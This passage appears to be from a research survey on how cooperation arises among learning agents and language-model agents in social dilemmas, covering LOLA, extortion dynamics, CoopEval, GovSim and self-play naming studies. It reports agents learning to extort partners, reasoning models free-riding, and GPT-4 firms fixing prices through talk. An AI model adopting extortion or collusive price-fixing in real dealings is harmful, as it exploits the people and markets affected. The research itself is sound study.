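Foerster and colleagues blamed defection on the assumption that the other agent is fixed, and designed a learning rule, LOLA, without it. Before a LOLA agent changes its policy, it works out how the change would affect the other agent's next learning step, and how that step would affect its own score. For example, an agent that answers defection with defection gives up some points now but makes defection less profitable for the other agent, which then learns to defect less. Pairs of LOLA agents scored −1.06 on average, close to full cooperation. They played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 20.8% for independent learners.

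The researchers built in the idea that the other agent learns and can be influenced, and gave each agent access to the other's internal parameters, but they did not program tit-for-tat. In a more complex game, an agent earned a point for any coin it collected, but if the coin was the other agent's colour, that agent lost 2 points. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, while independent learners took coins regardless of colour.

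*COLA* (2022) points out that the basic form of LOLA also wrongly treats the other agent as a naive learner when both agents use LOLA. Each agent then tries to shape the other's learning without accounting for the other's attempts to shape its own.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained agents to maximise their total score over many games in a row, while a naive partner kept learning. The agents' memory covered the whole series, so they could discover how their moves changed what the partner learned without calculating its next learning step.

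These agents learned to extort naive partners, which means making cooperation worthwhile for the partner while keeping most of the benefit. With the payoffs above, suppose an agent always defects after its partner defects and cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates. A partner that always defects gets 0 per round against it, and a partner that always cooperates gets 0.6. A partner that learns from its score will therefore move towards cooperation, even though the extortioner gets 1.2 per round, twice as much as the partner and more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation.

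When Meulemans and colleagues let two extortioners train against each other, both became cooperative. Wolfe and Plotkin's condition helps explain why. The extortioner in the example responds to cooperation with an r of 0.8, well above the required 0.5. If both agents play this way, each can gain by cooperating more.

An agent first has to learn extortion, which it does by playing partners it can watch learning. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, while groups that also contained naive learners reached cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues think the same two pressures explain LOLA's success. A LOLA agent that looks only a few learning steps ahead is in effect training against both a naive learner and another extortioner. When the researchers made the agents look many steps ahead, the second pressure disappeared, and both agents kept trying to extort each other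 and scored poorly.

### Cooperation learned from varied partners

All these methods depend on researchers deciding which agents are naive and which are learning-aware, or telling agents how their partners learn. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents could reach cooperation without either. They proposed that one agent can play both roles if it remembers the whole game. It can adapt to its partner during a game without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning, so it resembles a naive learner that adapts very quickly. Training changes its parameters more slowly, from one game to the next, and can discover how to exploit partners that adapt.

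In the experiment, agents played 100-round games with the same payoffs as in the extortion example. Each learning agent was a small neural network that read the game round by round and kept a running memory of it. It played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed agent, which never learned and followed five randomly chosen probabilities like those in Foerster and colleagues' study. Nobody told the learning agent which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out from the partner's moves.

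Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. The first, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is standard and makes actions more likely when they lead to higher scores than expected. The second, which they call predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains the network to predict everything that happens in a game, including both players' moves and the agent's own rewards. To choose a move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours the move with the higher predicted score. A PPI agent first learns to predict 200,000 games between fixed agents, then trains on its own games in 30 phases.

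With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate stably with each other over the course of training, in results averaged over ten runs. The researchers then repeated the experiment twice, changing one part of the design each time. In one version, each agent learned at the start of a game whether its partner was another learning agent and, if it was a fixed agent, what its five probabilities were. In the other, the learning agents played only each other. In both versions, the learning agents came to defect against each other.

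Agents cooperated less when they knew more about their partners. Weis and colleagues argue that this happens because an agent that already knows its partner's policy doesn't need to learn to adapt during the game. If it doesn't adapt, its partners have nothing to exploit, so the process that leads through extortion to cooperation never starts. The version without fixed agents is harder to interpret for PPI, because the researchers also replaced the games it initially learned from with random sequences of moves. For A2C, they removed only the fixed agents, and cooperation still collapsed.

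### Testing the steps separately

To test this explanation, Weis and colleagues reproduced each step separately. First, they trained a PPI agent only against fixed agents. When they tested it against specific fixed strategies, it worked out the best response to each within a single game.

Next, they froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt during a game, and the new agent learned to exploit this by pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms. The new agent took the larger share of the points, about 0.9 per round. The A2C version of the new agent earned about 1.25 per round, more than mutual cooperation yields, but its behaviour was irregular, and Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a complicated trick that worked on that particular opponent.

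Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Each agent's attempts at extortion led the other to cooperate more within a game, and training then reinforced this change. The PPI agents ended up cooperating. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs later fell back into mutual defection. The evidence for this explanation is therefore stronger for PPI than for A2C, even though both methods produced cooperation in the full experiment.

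These tests show that each step can happen, but not that the same steps produced cooperation when all the agents trained together. To check whether they did, Weis and colleagues looked at games from early in the full experiment. Learning agents of both kinds tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more as it went on. Against fixed agents that did not return cooperation, the learning agents mostly defected.

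The two altered versions of the experiment do not rule out a simpler explanation. Some of the randomly generated fixed agents behave rather like tit-for-tat, so a learning agent can discover from them that cooperation sometimes brings higher rewards. If it cannot tell a learning partner from one of these fixed agents, it may treat them alike. This would also explain why cooperation disappeared when the agents could identify their partners, and when there were no fixed agents to learn from. The separate tests favour Weis and colleagues' explanation, because the agents in the second test trained against a single adaptive opponent and still cooperated with each other afterwards. But the PPI agents had already learned to predict games between fixed agents, so these tests do not completely exclude the influence of tit-for-tat.

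### What was designed and what arose in training

The researchers chose the payoffs, the length of the games, the agents' memory and the mix of partners, and they hid the partners' identities. At least two of these choices were essential, since cooperation collapsed when the researchers revealed the identities or removed the fixed agents from the mix. During training, the agents learned to adapt within a game, to extort and to cooperate. The researchers rewarded them only for their own scores and gave them no rule about returning favours.

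The cooperation therefore meets the standard for emergence used here, although the researchers expected it. Weis and colleagues chose a mixed group because earlier work by Meulemans and colleagues had suggested that it would lead to cooperation, but they left the agents to find the behaviour themselves. The designers of hide-and-seek, by contrast, did not know what their arena would allow. Surprise is a poor test of whether a behaviour came from interaction, because it depends on what the designers expected.

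Weis and colleagues suggest that their result could extend to foundation models, which also learn in context and have trained on varied material. The experiment did not test this. It used small networks that had learned only to play one game, which had two moves and no messages.

### Whether any of these agents has a self-model

Baker and colleagues designed the hide-and-seek agents' network to process information about the agent itself, such as its position and speed, separately from information about other agents. The agent's information about itself did not represent how it behaves, so it does not count as a self-model in the sense used here.

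The PPI agents do have a self-model. Their network predicts the agent's own future moves as well as its partner's, and the agent uses both predictions when it simulates the next 15 rounds. Weis and colleagues use the word "self-model" for this part of the system, which they intended as a practical approximation of the embedded agents described in the previous section. The self-model did not emerge from the agents' interaction, because the researchers trained the network to predict the agent's own moves and wrote the procedure that uses those predictions.

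Cooperation did not depend on a built-in model that predicted the agent's own moves either. The A2C agents had no such model, and they also learned to cooperate in the mixed group. The agents did not need to recognise a partner as similar to themselves, because extortion works on any partner that adapts to how it is treated.

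## How far cooperation depends on the actions and channels the experimenter allows

The agents in the previous section could play only the game they had trained on, but a language model can play any game that fits in a prompt. Researchers can therefore put one model into many games, or change one rule and keep the same agents. Both kinds of experiment suggest that a cooperation rate depends on both the model and the game.

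### Cooperation rates in fixed games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 language models from seven developers in 38 standard games, over 51,906 trials. Most games lasted ten rounds. Each prompt explained the rules in words, labelled the actions with random letters instead of names such as "defect", stated the number of rounds and listed all earlier moves. Ten of the games tested cooperation, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games, in which each of four players puts between 0 and 10 tokens into a common pot.

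Averaged over these ten games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 Nano played against other language models, itself and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies. This difference in opponents cannot explain most of the gap, because in the first round, before either model had seen a move, Claude Opus 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5 Nano did so 2.4% of the time. The 25 models differed much less in games of pure coordination, where their success rates ranged from 62% to 85%.

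Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative. OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini). Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) and then 56.8% (Gemini 3). Neither trend held across all of the company's models: the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro (35.7% against 56.2%). Affonso attributes the differences mainly to each developer's post-training. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it, because developers change the data, model size and training method together.

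The last round gives some evidence of why a model cooperates, since its partner can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, which suggests it had been cooperating to keep its partner cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests it may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may not have reasoned about the game's end.

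A single sentence in the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to each model, with the options neutrally labelled L and R. They asked each model 50 times for its opening move and 50 times for its reply to each possible outcome of the previous round. Four of the five models always opened by cooperating, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times. When the researchers added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting nearly all the time. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" had this effect on all five. The original prompt had already stated that each agent's reward was its total points, so the sentence about maximising points added no information about the payoffs,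 but it apparently changed what the models took their task to be.

### Reasoning models as free-riders

In mid-2025, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues) suggested that training models to reason makes them less cooperative. The experiment had seven agents at a time play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a pot, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. With all seven agents in one group, each token contributed returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent that contributed it. The agents could not talk to each other, and their prompts gave them no goal.

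Agents that ran on conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. People in the experiment that inspired the design contributed 18.3. Agents that ran on o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5.4 tokens on average and free-rode 69% of the time. One explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

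Not all the other reasoning models behaved this way. Agents using o3-mini free-rode 7% of the time at low reasoning effort, never at medium effort and 30% of the time at high effort. Another early reasoning model, o1-preview, free-rode 51% of the time, but that figure and the high-effort figure for o3-mini each come from a single run. These reasoning models also differ from the conventional ones in other ways. Affonso's data allow a closer comparison because two models played the same games with and without extended reasoning. The reasoning made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with it and 39.8% without it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with it and 28.5% without it.

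Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also let agents choose in each round between a group with sanctions and a group without them. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or to take three away. People in the earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. The most cooperative models contributed about as much as the human players, but a game without sanctions would not have shown that they rewarded and punished differently.

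### Selfish strategies in large groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied what happens when people choose their agents based on results. They asked three models to write strategies for three dilemmas: a public goods game, a game in which players harvest a resource that shrinks under heavy use, and one in which players can avert a disaster only if at least half of them contribute. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, using words such as "altruistic", and half asked for a selfish one. The models then turned their strategies into code, so the researchers could run large groups with little computation.

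The researchers simulated 512 users with one agent each. After every four games, each user compared scores with a random other user and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other had done better. After about 2,000 rounds of copying, the populations looked like this:

| Game | Agents with group-serving strategies, groups of 4 | The same, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
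|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare is the group's total score on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

Each agent in this simulation followed fixed code, so none became more selfish. Instead, users abandoned the agents that earned less. The payoffs explain much of the effect of group size. In the public goods game, each contribution doubles before everyone shares it, so contributors get back half of their contribution in a group of 4 and about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of agents with group-serving strategies, and these groups can score well enough to attract imitators.

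The agents had two moves, could not communicate, and saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. Willis and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest that, to avoid such results, large populations may need reputations or ways to communicate.

### What a small set of moves can reveal

Researchers can test strategies exhaustively in a game with only two moves. In a seven-round game with four players, an agent that sees only how many of its three opponents cooperated can face 5,461 different histories, and Willis and colleagues ran every strategy through all of them. These tests show whether an agent opens by cooperating, reciprocates cooperation, forgives a defection or defects in the last round. They measure the agent's disposition, meaning how it regularly chooses among the available moves.

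Experiments cannot reveal a form of cooperation that the available moves cannot express. In a two-move game, the players cannot split a job between them, promise compensation or expel a cheat. They can try to signal with a move, for instance by defecting once as a warning, but the move looks the same as a mistake or an attempt at exploitation. A scale from 0 to 10 tokens lets players choose how generous to be, but it doesn't give them another way to be generous. Box surfing was possible only because the hide-and-seek environment let agents combine movement and grabbing in ways its designers had not considered.

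An agent that defects in such a game may be unwilling to cooperate, or it may lack a safe way to do so. Researchers can test which is true by giving the same agents more options.

### Adding ways to cooperate

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four such additions, which they call cooperation mechanisms, in *CoopEval*. Six language models with selfish goals played one another in four social dilemmas. The first two were a Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the third, a trust game, one player decided whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the fourth, the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each named a price, and the player with the lower price received a bonus at the other's expense. When the models played a single round without any mechanism, they almost always defected, with or without extended reasoning.

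None of the mechanisms removes a move or adds points to the game. Their effect is easiest to see in the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

In a repeated game, the same two players have some probability of meeting again after each round. Suppose both cooperate until one defects, and then both defect in every later round. The player who defects first gains 1 point at once and loses 1 point in each later round. If the game is at least as likely to continue as to stop after each round, there will be at least one later round on average, so defecting brings no net gain.

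In the reputation setup, players get a new partner each round and see how that partner has treated others. Defecting against one partner can therefore make later partners less willing to cooperate.

Mediation gives players a third option, letting a mediator choose their move according to a published plan. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than defecting. It earns 2 points instead of 1 if the other player also delegates, and the same as defecting if the other player cooperates or defects directly.

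Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on their moves. If a player who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating then earns 2 points whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1.

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, reports the average results on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates:

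| Mechanism | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with the partner's record and the records of its past partners | 0.227 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.801 |

The models that defected almost throughout the plain games came fairly close to full cooperation when they could sign contracts, so their defection was not due to a general unwillingness to cooperate.

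Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can, in theory, stabilize any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. They suggest that the results differ because some mechanisms are easier for agents to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, while an agent that reads a record of past games has to work out what the record implies. The models did worse when they received longer records, and in the reputation games their written reasoning expressed uncertainty about other players far more often. Tewolde and colleagues caution that they tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, and that another version of reputation might work better, such as one that lets agents agree on how to judge a record.

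The researchers also simulated a population in which models became more common when they scored well. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, died out, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average rose above 0.99. Selection for individual success therefore favoured cooperation when the rules rewarded individual models for cooperating. In Willis and colleagues' large groups, which had no such mechanism, it favoured selfish strategies. The next section covers similarity signals, another mechanism of this kind.

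### Sharing a resource, with and without talk

CoopEval's mediators and contracts are designed for cooperation, whereas agents can use conversation for many purposes, including misleading one another or talking about nothing in particular. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested how agents use conversation in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it freely. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses permanently. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

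If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and the lake is full again the next month. If each catches 12 tons, 40 remain and grow to 80. Another month at 12 tons each leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to catch 60 tons and empty the lake. Each agent has some reason to take a little too much, because one extra ton now means two fewer in the lake next month, but all five agents share that loss. Even selfish agents do worse if the lake collapses. If they empty it in the first month, they get 20 tons each on average, while a well-run lake would give each of them 120 tons over the year.

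Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times in each version. Of the 13 models in their main comparison, only five kept a resource going for the full 12 months in at least one run. The table shows these five and, for contrast, one of the smallest models. Overuse is the share of catches that exceeded the sustainable limit.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Overuse |
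|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 10.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 21.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 15.7% |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0% |

Overuse counts how many catches exceeded the limit, not by how much, so it is hard to interpret on its own. Llama-3-8B had lower overuse than Qwen-110B, even though Llama-3-8B's groups always destroyed the resource in the first month.

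The researchers found that groups that could talk had 21% less overuse than groups that could not. Negotiation made up 62% of the conversations. The rules did not mention quotas or agreements, so the agents themselves chose to use conversation to limit the catch. However, all the agents in a group ran on the same model, which may have made it easier for them to agree.

Talk was a weak defence against an agent instructed to maximise its own profit. In a further test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a habit of limiting their catches before such an agent joined them. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In at least one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less. They could argue with it or change their own catches, but the simulation did not let them fine it or keep it off the lake, so the test does not show whether they would have punished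 it if they could.

Many groups seem to have failed because they did not foresee the effect of their catches. Piatti and colleagues found that groups survived significantly longer with one sentence added to the prompt. According to Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, the sentence gave a specific limit and warned that the stock would shrink if everyone took more. This gave the agents the result of the calculation without asking them to be kind.

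This may explain why newer models with reasoning training do well in GovSim although some of them free-ride in public goods games. Another replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025), largely reproduced the original results and also tested Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. These reasoning models outperformed general-purpose models of similar size. In the public goods game, an agent that calculates its own payoff finds that every token it contributes loses money unless others respond. In GovSim, the same kind of calculation shows that an empty lake is bad for the agent too. Better reasoning can therefore increase cooperation in one game and reduce it in the other even if the agent's goal stays the same.

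### Removing hints from the prompt

Even when agents can communicate, they may cooperate because of how the prompt is worded. In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this influence by leaving out suggestions such as "you may cooperate" and terms such as "price war", which might reveal what the experiment was about. They call cooperation spontaneous only if it does not come from such cues or from a model's general training to be agreeable. They placed GPT-4 agents in three competitive situations and compared groups with and without the ability to talk.

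In the first, 24 players each chose a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average won. Without discussion, the choices varied widely. They moved closer together as the number of discussion rounds rose from zero to three, and many players wrote that they agreed with the group. Wu and colleagues treat this as cooperation, but the prize rule makes it coordination in the sense used here. Each winner received 100 credits, regardless of how many players won. If all 24 picked the same number, they all won, and a player who broke the agreement could not win more.

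The second situation is a better test because each side could gain by undercutting the other. Two agents ran competing firms and set prices for hundreds of rounds, each told to maximise its own profit. Both would charge about 6 if each made its best reply to the other's price, and about 8 if they acted as one company. Agents that could not talk settled at about 7 after 400 rounds. Agents that could talk began to discuss prices within the first 30 rounds and eventually charged close to 8. When the researchers cut off communication after 400 rounds, prices settled between 7 and 8, so the highest prices depended on continued talk.

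In the third, 100 agents had to leave a room through three exits after an earthquake. Communication made little difference to how quickly they escaped. After 30 rounds, 92.2 agents on average had escaped with communication and 88.4 without it, and after 50 rounds almost all had escaped in both cases. However, agents that could communicate spread more evenly across the exits.

Wu and colleagues tested how much instructions matter by adding direct orders to cooperate or descriptions of an uncooperative character. When told to cooperate, all 24 players chose the same number after one round of discussion in all 15 runs. Players described as uncooperative chose much more varied numbers. Firms encouraged to cooperate raised their prices sooner and kept them steadier. The researchers did not restore the individual hint words they had removed, so the comparison measures the effect of an order rather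 than of those words. Pal and colleagues' results suggest that even a short addition to the instructions can have a large effect.

Wu and colleagues argue that the agents learned to cooperate during the game, because the groups without orders reached agreement gradually. This does show that the discussion mattered, but agents with a trained habit of agreeing would also need time to settle on a number or a price. Some prompts still encouraged joint planning. The number game's prompt told players they could use the discussion to form a strategy, and the firms' prompt invited them to raise any topic that might increase their profit.

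### Whether a supplied mechanism makes cooperation designed

In most of these experiments, cooperation increased after the researchers supplied a contract, a mediator or a chance to talk. The argument that the researchers therefore designed the cooperation too is most convincing for contracts. Under the contract described above, cooperating earns an agent more whatever the other player does, so an agent that cooperates has only found the best move in the new game. It also gives nothing up, so its move no longer counts as cooperation in the sense used here. Tewolde and colleagues selected their mechanisms because each can make mutual cooperation stable.

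One reply is that the agents still have to choose to use what they are given. In CoopEval, they could ignore the mediator or defect despite a contract. All four mechanisms offer the same theoretical guarantee, yet the scores ranged from 0.227 to 0.801, so the guarantee alone cannot explain them. Models also used the same channel differently. Wu and colleagues found that discussion brought GPT-4 agents' choices closer together in the number game but did little for GPT-3.5 agents, whose choices sometimes became more scattered.

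The reply shows that the agents contribute something, but not that their interaction produced it. An agent that understands a contract may decide to sign it before any other agent has acted. Its choice would then reflect a skill or disposition it already had, and five such agents would be making the same sensible decision independently. Researchers could test this by offering the contract to one agent at a time, with a simple scripted program as its partner. If agents signed just as often, interaction with other language models would not be needed to explain their choice.

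An open channel leaves more for the agents to work out together. The two firms could talk about anything, and nobody had told them to fix prices. They reached a higher price with conversation than without it, though their goal and model were the same in both cases. By the standard used here, their agreement is the best candidate for emergent cooperation among these experiments, but it is not a clear case. The prompt directed the conversation towards profit, and price-fixing must have appeared many times in GPT-4's training text, so the idea was probably not new to either agent. They still had to agree on a price and rely on each other to keep to it.

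## Games in which agents are told they face a copy of themselves

Agents may learn what their partner is like by talking or playing repeatedly. Researchers can also tell an agent about its partner and see whether this changes its move. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, recent models nearly always defected in one-round social dilemmas, which provides a baseline for such tests. If these models cooperate once the prompt says that their partner resembles them, that statement is probably the cause.

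Such a change could have several explanations. An agent may react to what it associates with a label, such as its own name. It may work out its best move from the information that its partner reasons the same way it does. Or it may recognise a copy of itself from how the partner plays.

### A public goods game with a named opponent

In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), pairs of language models played a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The pool then grew by 60%, and the players shared it equally.

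Suppose one player contributes 8 points and the other contributes 2. The pool grows from 10 points to 16, so each player gets 8 back. The player who contributed 8 kept 2 and ends with 10, the same as if neither had contributed anything. The free-rider, who contributed 2, kept 8 and ends with 16, the same as if both had contributed everything.

In half of the games, the prompt described the opponent as "another AI agent". In the other half, it used the model's own name, so GPT-4o was told it would play with GPT-4o. The prompt also instructed each model either to prioritise collective welfare or to maximise its own payoff, or it gave only the rules. Long and Teplica ran 100 games for every combination of instructions. In each round, they restated the rules and the opponent's name and asked for the model's reasoning before its contribution.

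This study paired GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, so no model played itself. The study therefore measured the effect of telling a model that it was playing itself, whether or not the model believed it.

When both players had selfish instructions, they contributed more if the prompt used their own name. GPT-4o's contribution rose by 2.98 points per round on average and Claude Sonnet 4's by 3.25. When both had collective instructions, the name lowered GPT-4o's contribution by 2.25 points and Qwen3's by 2.83. With neutral instructions, the name changed contributions by about half a point at most.

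Every model except Llama 4 already showed a gap of 2 to 3 points in the first round, before the players had seen any moves, so only the prompt can explain it. The cause is less clear in later rounds, because both players' prompts had changed and each player was also reacting to the other's contributions.

The increase under selfish instructions fits the theory that even a selfish agent has a reason to cooperate with its copies, but the decrease under collective instructions does not. Long and Teplica suggest that the models given collective instructions became wary of defection, but are uncertain because the models seldom commented on playing against themselves. When they did, they sometimes remarked that both players had similar reasoning abilities.

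### Rewording the prompt

In a small share of rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 commented in its reasoning on the repeated instructions. In one game, it complained of "the SEVENTH reminder" about the rules and its opponent's name. It may have taken the repetition as a hint about how to play, so the experiment itself may have influenced its choices.

Long and Teplica therefore ran the study again with reworded prompts. They also stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name, and asking for reasoning. The table shows how much more each model contributed per round when the prompt used that model's name, first with the original prompts and then with the reworded ones.

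| Model | Both players collective | Both neutral | Both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25, then −0.47 | +0.51, then +0.30 | +2.98, then +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44, then −0.26 | +0.47, then +0.18 | +3.25, then +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10, then +0.35 | +0.19, then −0.17 | +1.96, then −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83, then −0.08 | +0.11, then −0.40 | +2.64, then −0.63 |

GPT-4o's increase under selfish instructions almost vanished, and the remaining increase was not statistically significant. Across all four models and nine combinations of instructions, the largest effect in either direction fell from 4.18 points to 1.29. Of the 36 average differences, 14 changed sign, though some were close to zero.

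Long and Teplica still found significant differences for five or six of the nine combinations, and they consider the two studies' results broadly consistent. But if the models had a stable response to playing themselves, paraphrasing the rules should not have reversed so many of the effects. The researchers changed the wording, the reminders and the request for reasoning at the same time, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

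### Four real copies

In a third study, four copies of one model played together, all with the same instructions. When those instructions were collective, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more if the prompt used its own name, and Llama 4 contributed up to 1.5 points more. Qwen3 contributed more for the first five rounds. In the first study, using the name had made all three models contribute less when both players had collective instructions.

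With selfish instructions, the name led Qwen3 to contribute up to 2.5 points more and Llama 4 to defect earlier, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. GPT-4o showed no significant difference under any instructions.

The players in this study were copies of one another whether or not the prompt said so. Long and Teplica were therefore again comparing two descriptions of the same kind of opponent. To test for recognition, they would have had to leave the opponents unnamed and compare games between copies with games between different models. Even then, the players would have had little information for recognizing a copy, because after each round they learned only the total contribution and their own score.

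### The AI Self-Awareness Index

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) proposed measuring self-awareness with the number game from the previous section, in which the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the other players choose at random between 0 and 100, their average should be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If they all guess 33 by the same reasoning, the best guess is 22, and one more step leads to about 15. Repeating the step forever leads to 0, the game's only equilibrium.

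Kim asked 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a guess, describing the opponents as humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you". Each model answered 50 times under each of the three descriptions, for 4,200 trials in total. No opponents existed, so this is one of the "pseudo-interaction" designs mentioned at the start.

A model counted as self-aware if it guessed significantly lower against both kinds of AI opponent than against humans, and if its median guess against "AI models like you" was no higher than its median guess against other AI models. Of the 28 models, 21 met both conditions. The table gives the median guesses of seven models.

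| Model | Humans | Other AI models | "AI models like you" | Self-aware by Kim's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 21 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 | No |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 | No |

Kim concludes that self-awareness emerges as models advance, and that self-aware models consider themselves the most rational, followed by other AI models and then humans. Kim uses "self-awareness" to mean the ability to adjust one's strategy to the type of opponent, and makes no claim about consciousness.

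### Why a lower guess is weak evidence of self-awareness

Most of the index depends on the difference between humans and AI models, which tells us little about how a model sees itself. A person who guesses 20 against strangers and 0 against game theorists has thought about the opponents, but this doesn't test the person's self-awareness. The models were also right not to expect humans to choose 0. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, notes that people's first guesses in the original experiment clustered near 37, which makes the best reply about 25.

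Only the words "like you" refer to the model itself, and they had a small effect. Among the 21 models that passed, changing the opponents from humans to AI models lowered the median guess by 15.64 points on average, and adding "like you" lowered it by another 1.15. OpenAI's o1 guessed 0 in every trial against either kind of AI opponent, so it counts as self-aware even though adding "like you" did not change its guesses.

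Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite reacted most strongly to "like you". Its median guess rose by 12 points, which was the wrong direction, so it failed the test. Kim describes this as broken self-reference. But if this small model expected models like itself to reason less deeply than other AI models, raising its guess was sensible.

Kim points out that 12 of the models already had a median guess of 0 against other AI models, so their median could not fall further. Their average guesses give some evidence that the phrase "AI models like you" mattered. GPT-4.1 averaged 5.10 against other AI models and 0.86 when the phrase was used, and the average fell for 20 of the 21 models. However, the phrase may also suggest that the opponents are advanced, and even a model that knows nothing about its own reasoning would have reason to guess lower against advanced opponents. Kim could test this with another description,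 such as "expert game theorists". If that lowered guesses as much, reasoning about the opponents' ability would be enough to explain the result.

The number game is also a poor test of how an agent reasons about copies. Copies that all choose the same number tie, whatever the number is, so an agent that fully expected the others to match its choice would have no reason to prefer 0 to 50.

Some models may not work out their guesses. Teo tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model in the number game and a public goods game, and concluded that the models retrieve a fixed depth of reasoning for each type of game. In the public goods game, they cooperated more when the number of rounds was indefinite than when it was fixed, but they did not defect in the final round even when the prompt identified it as final. They seem to have reacted to the type of game without tracking which round they were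 in.

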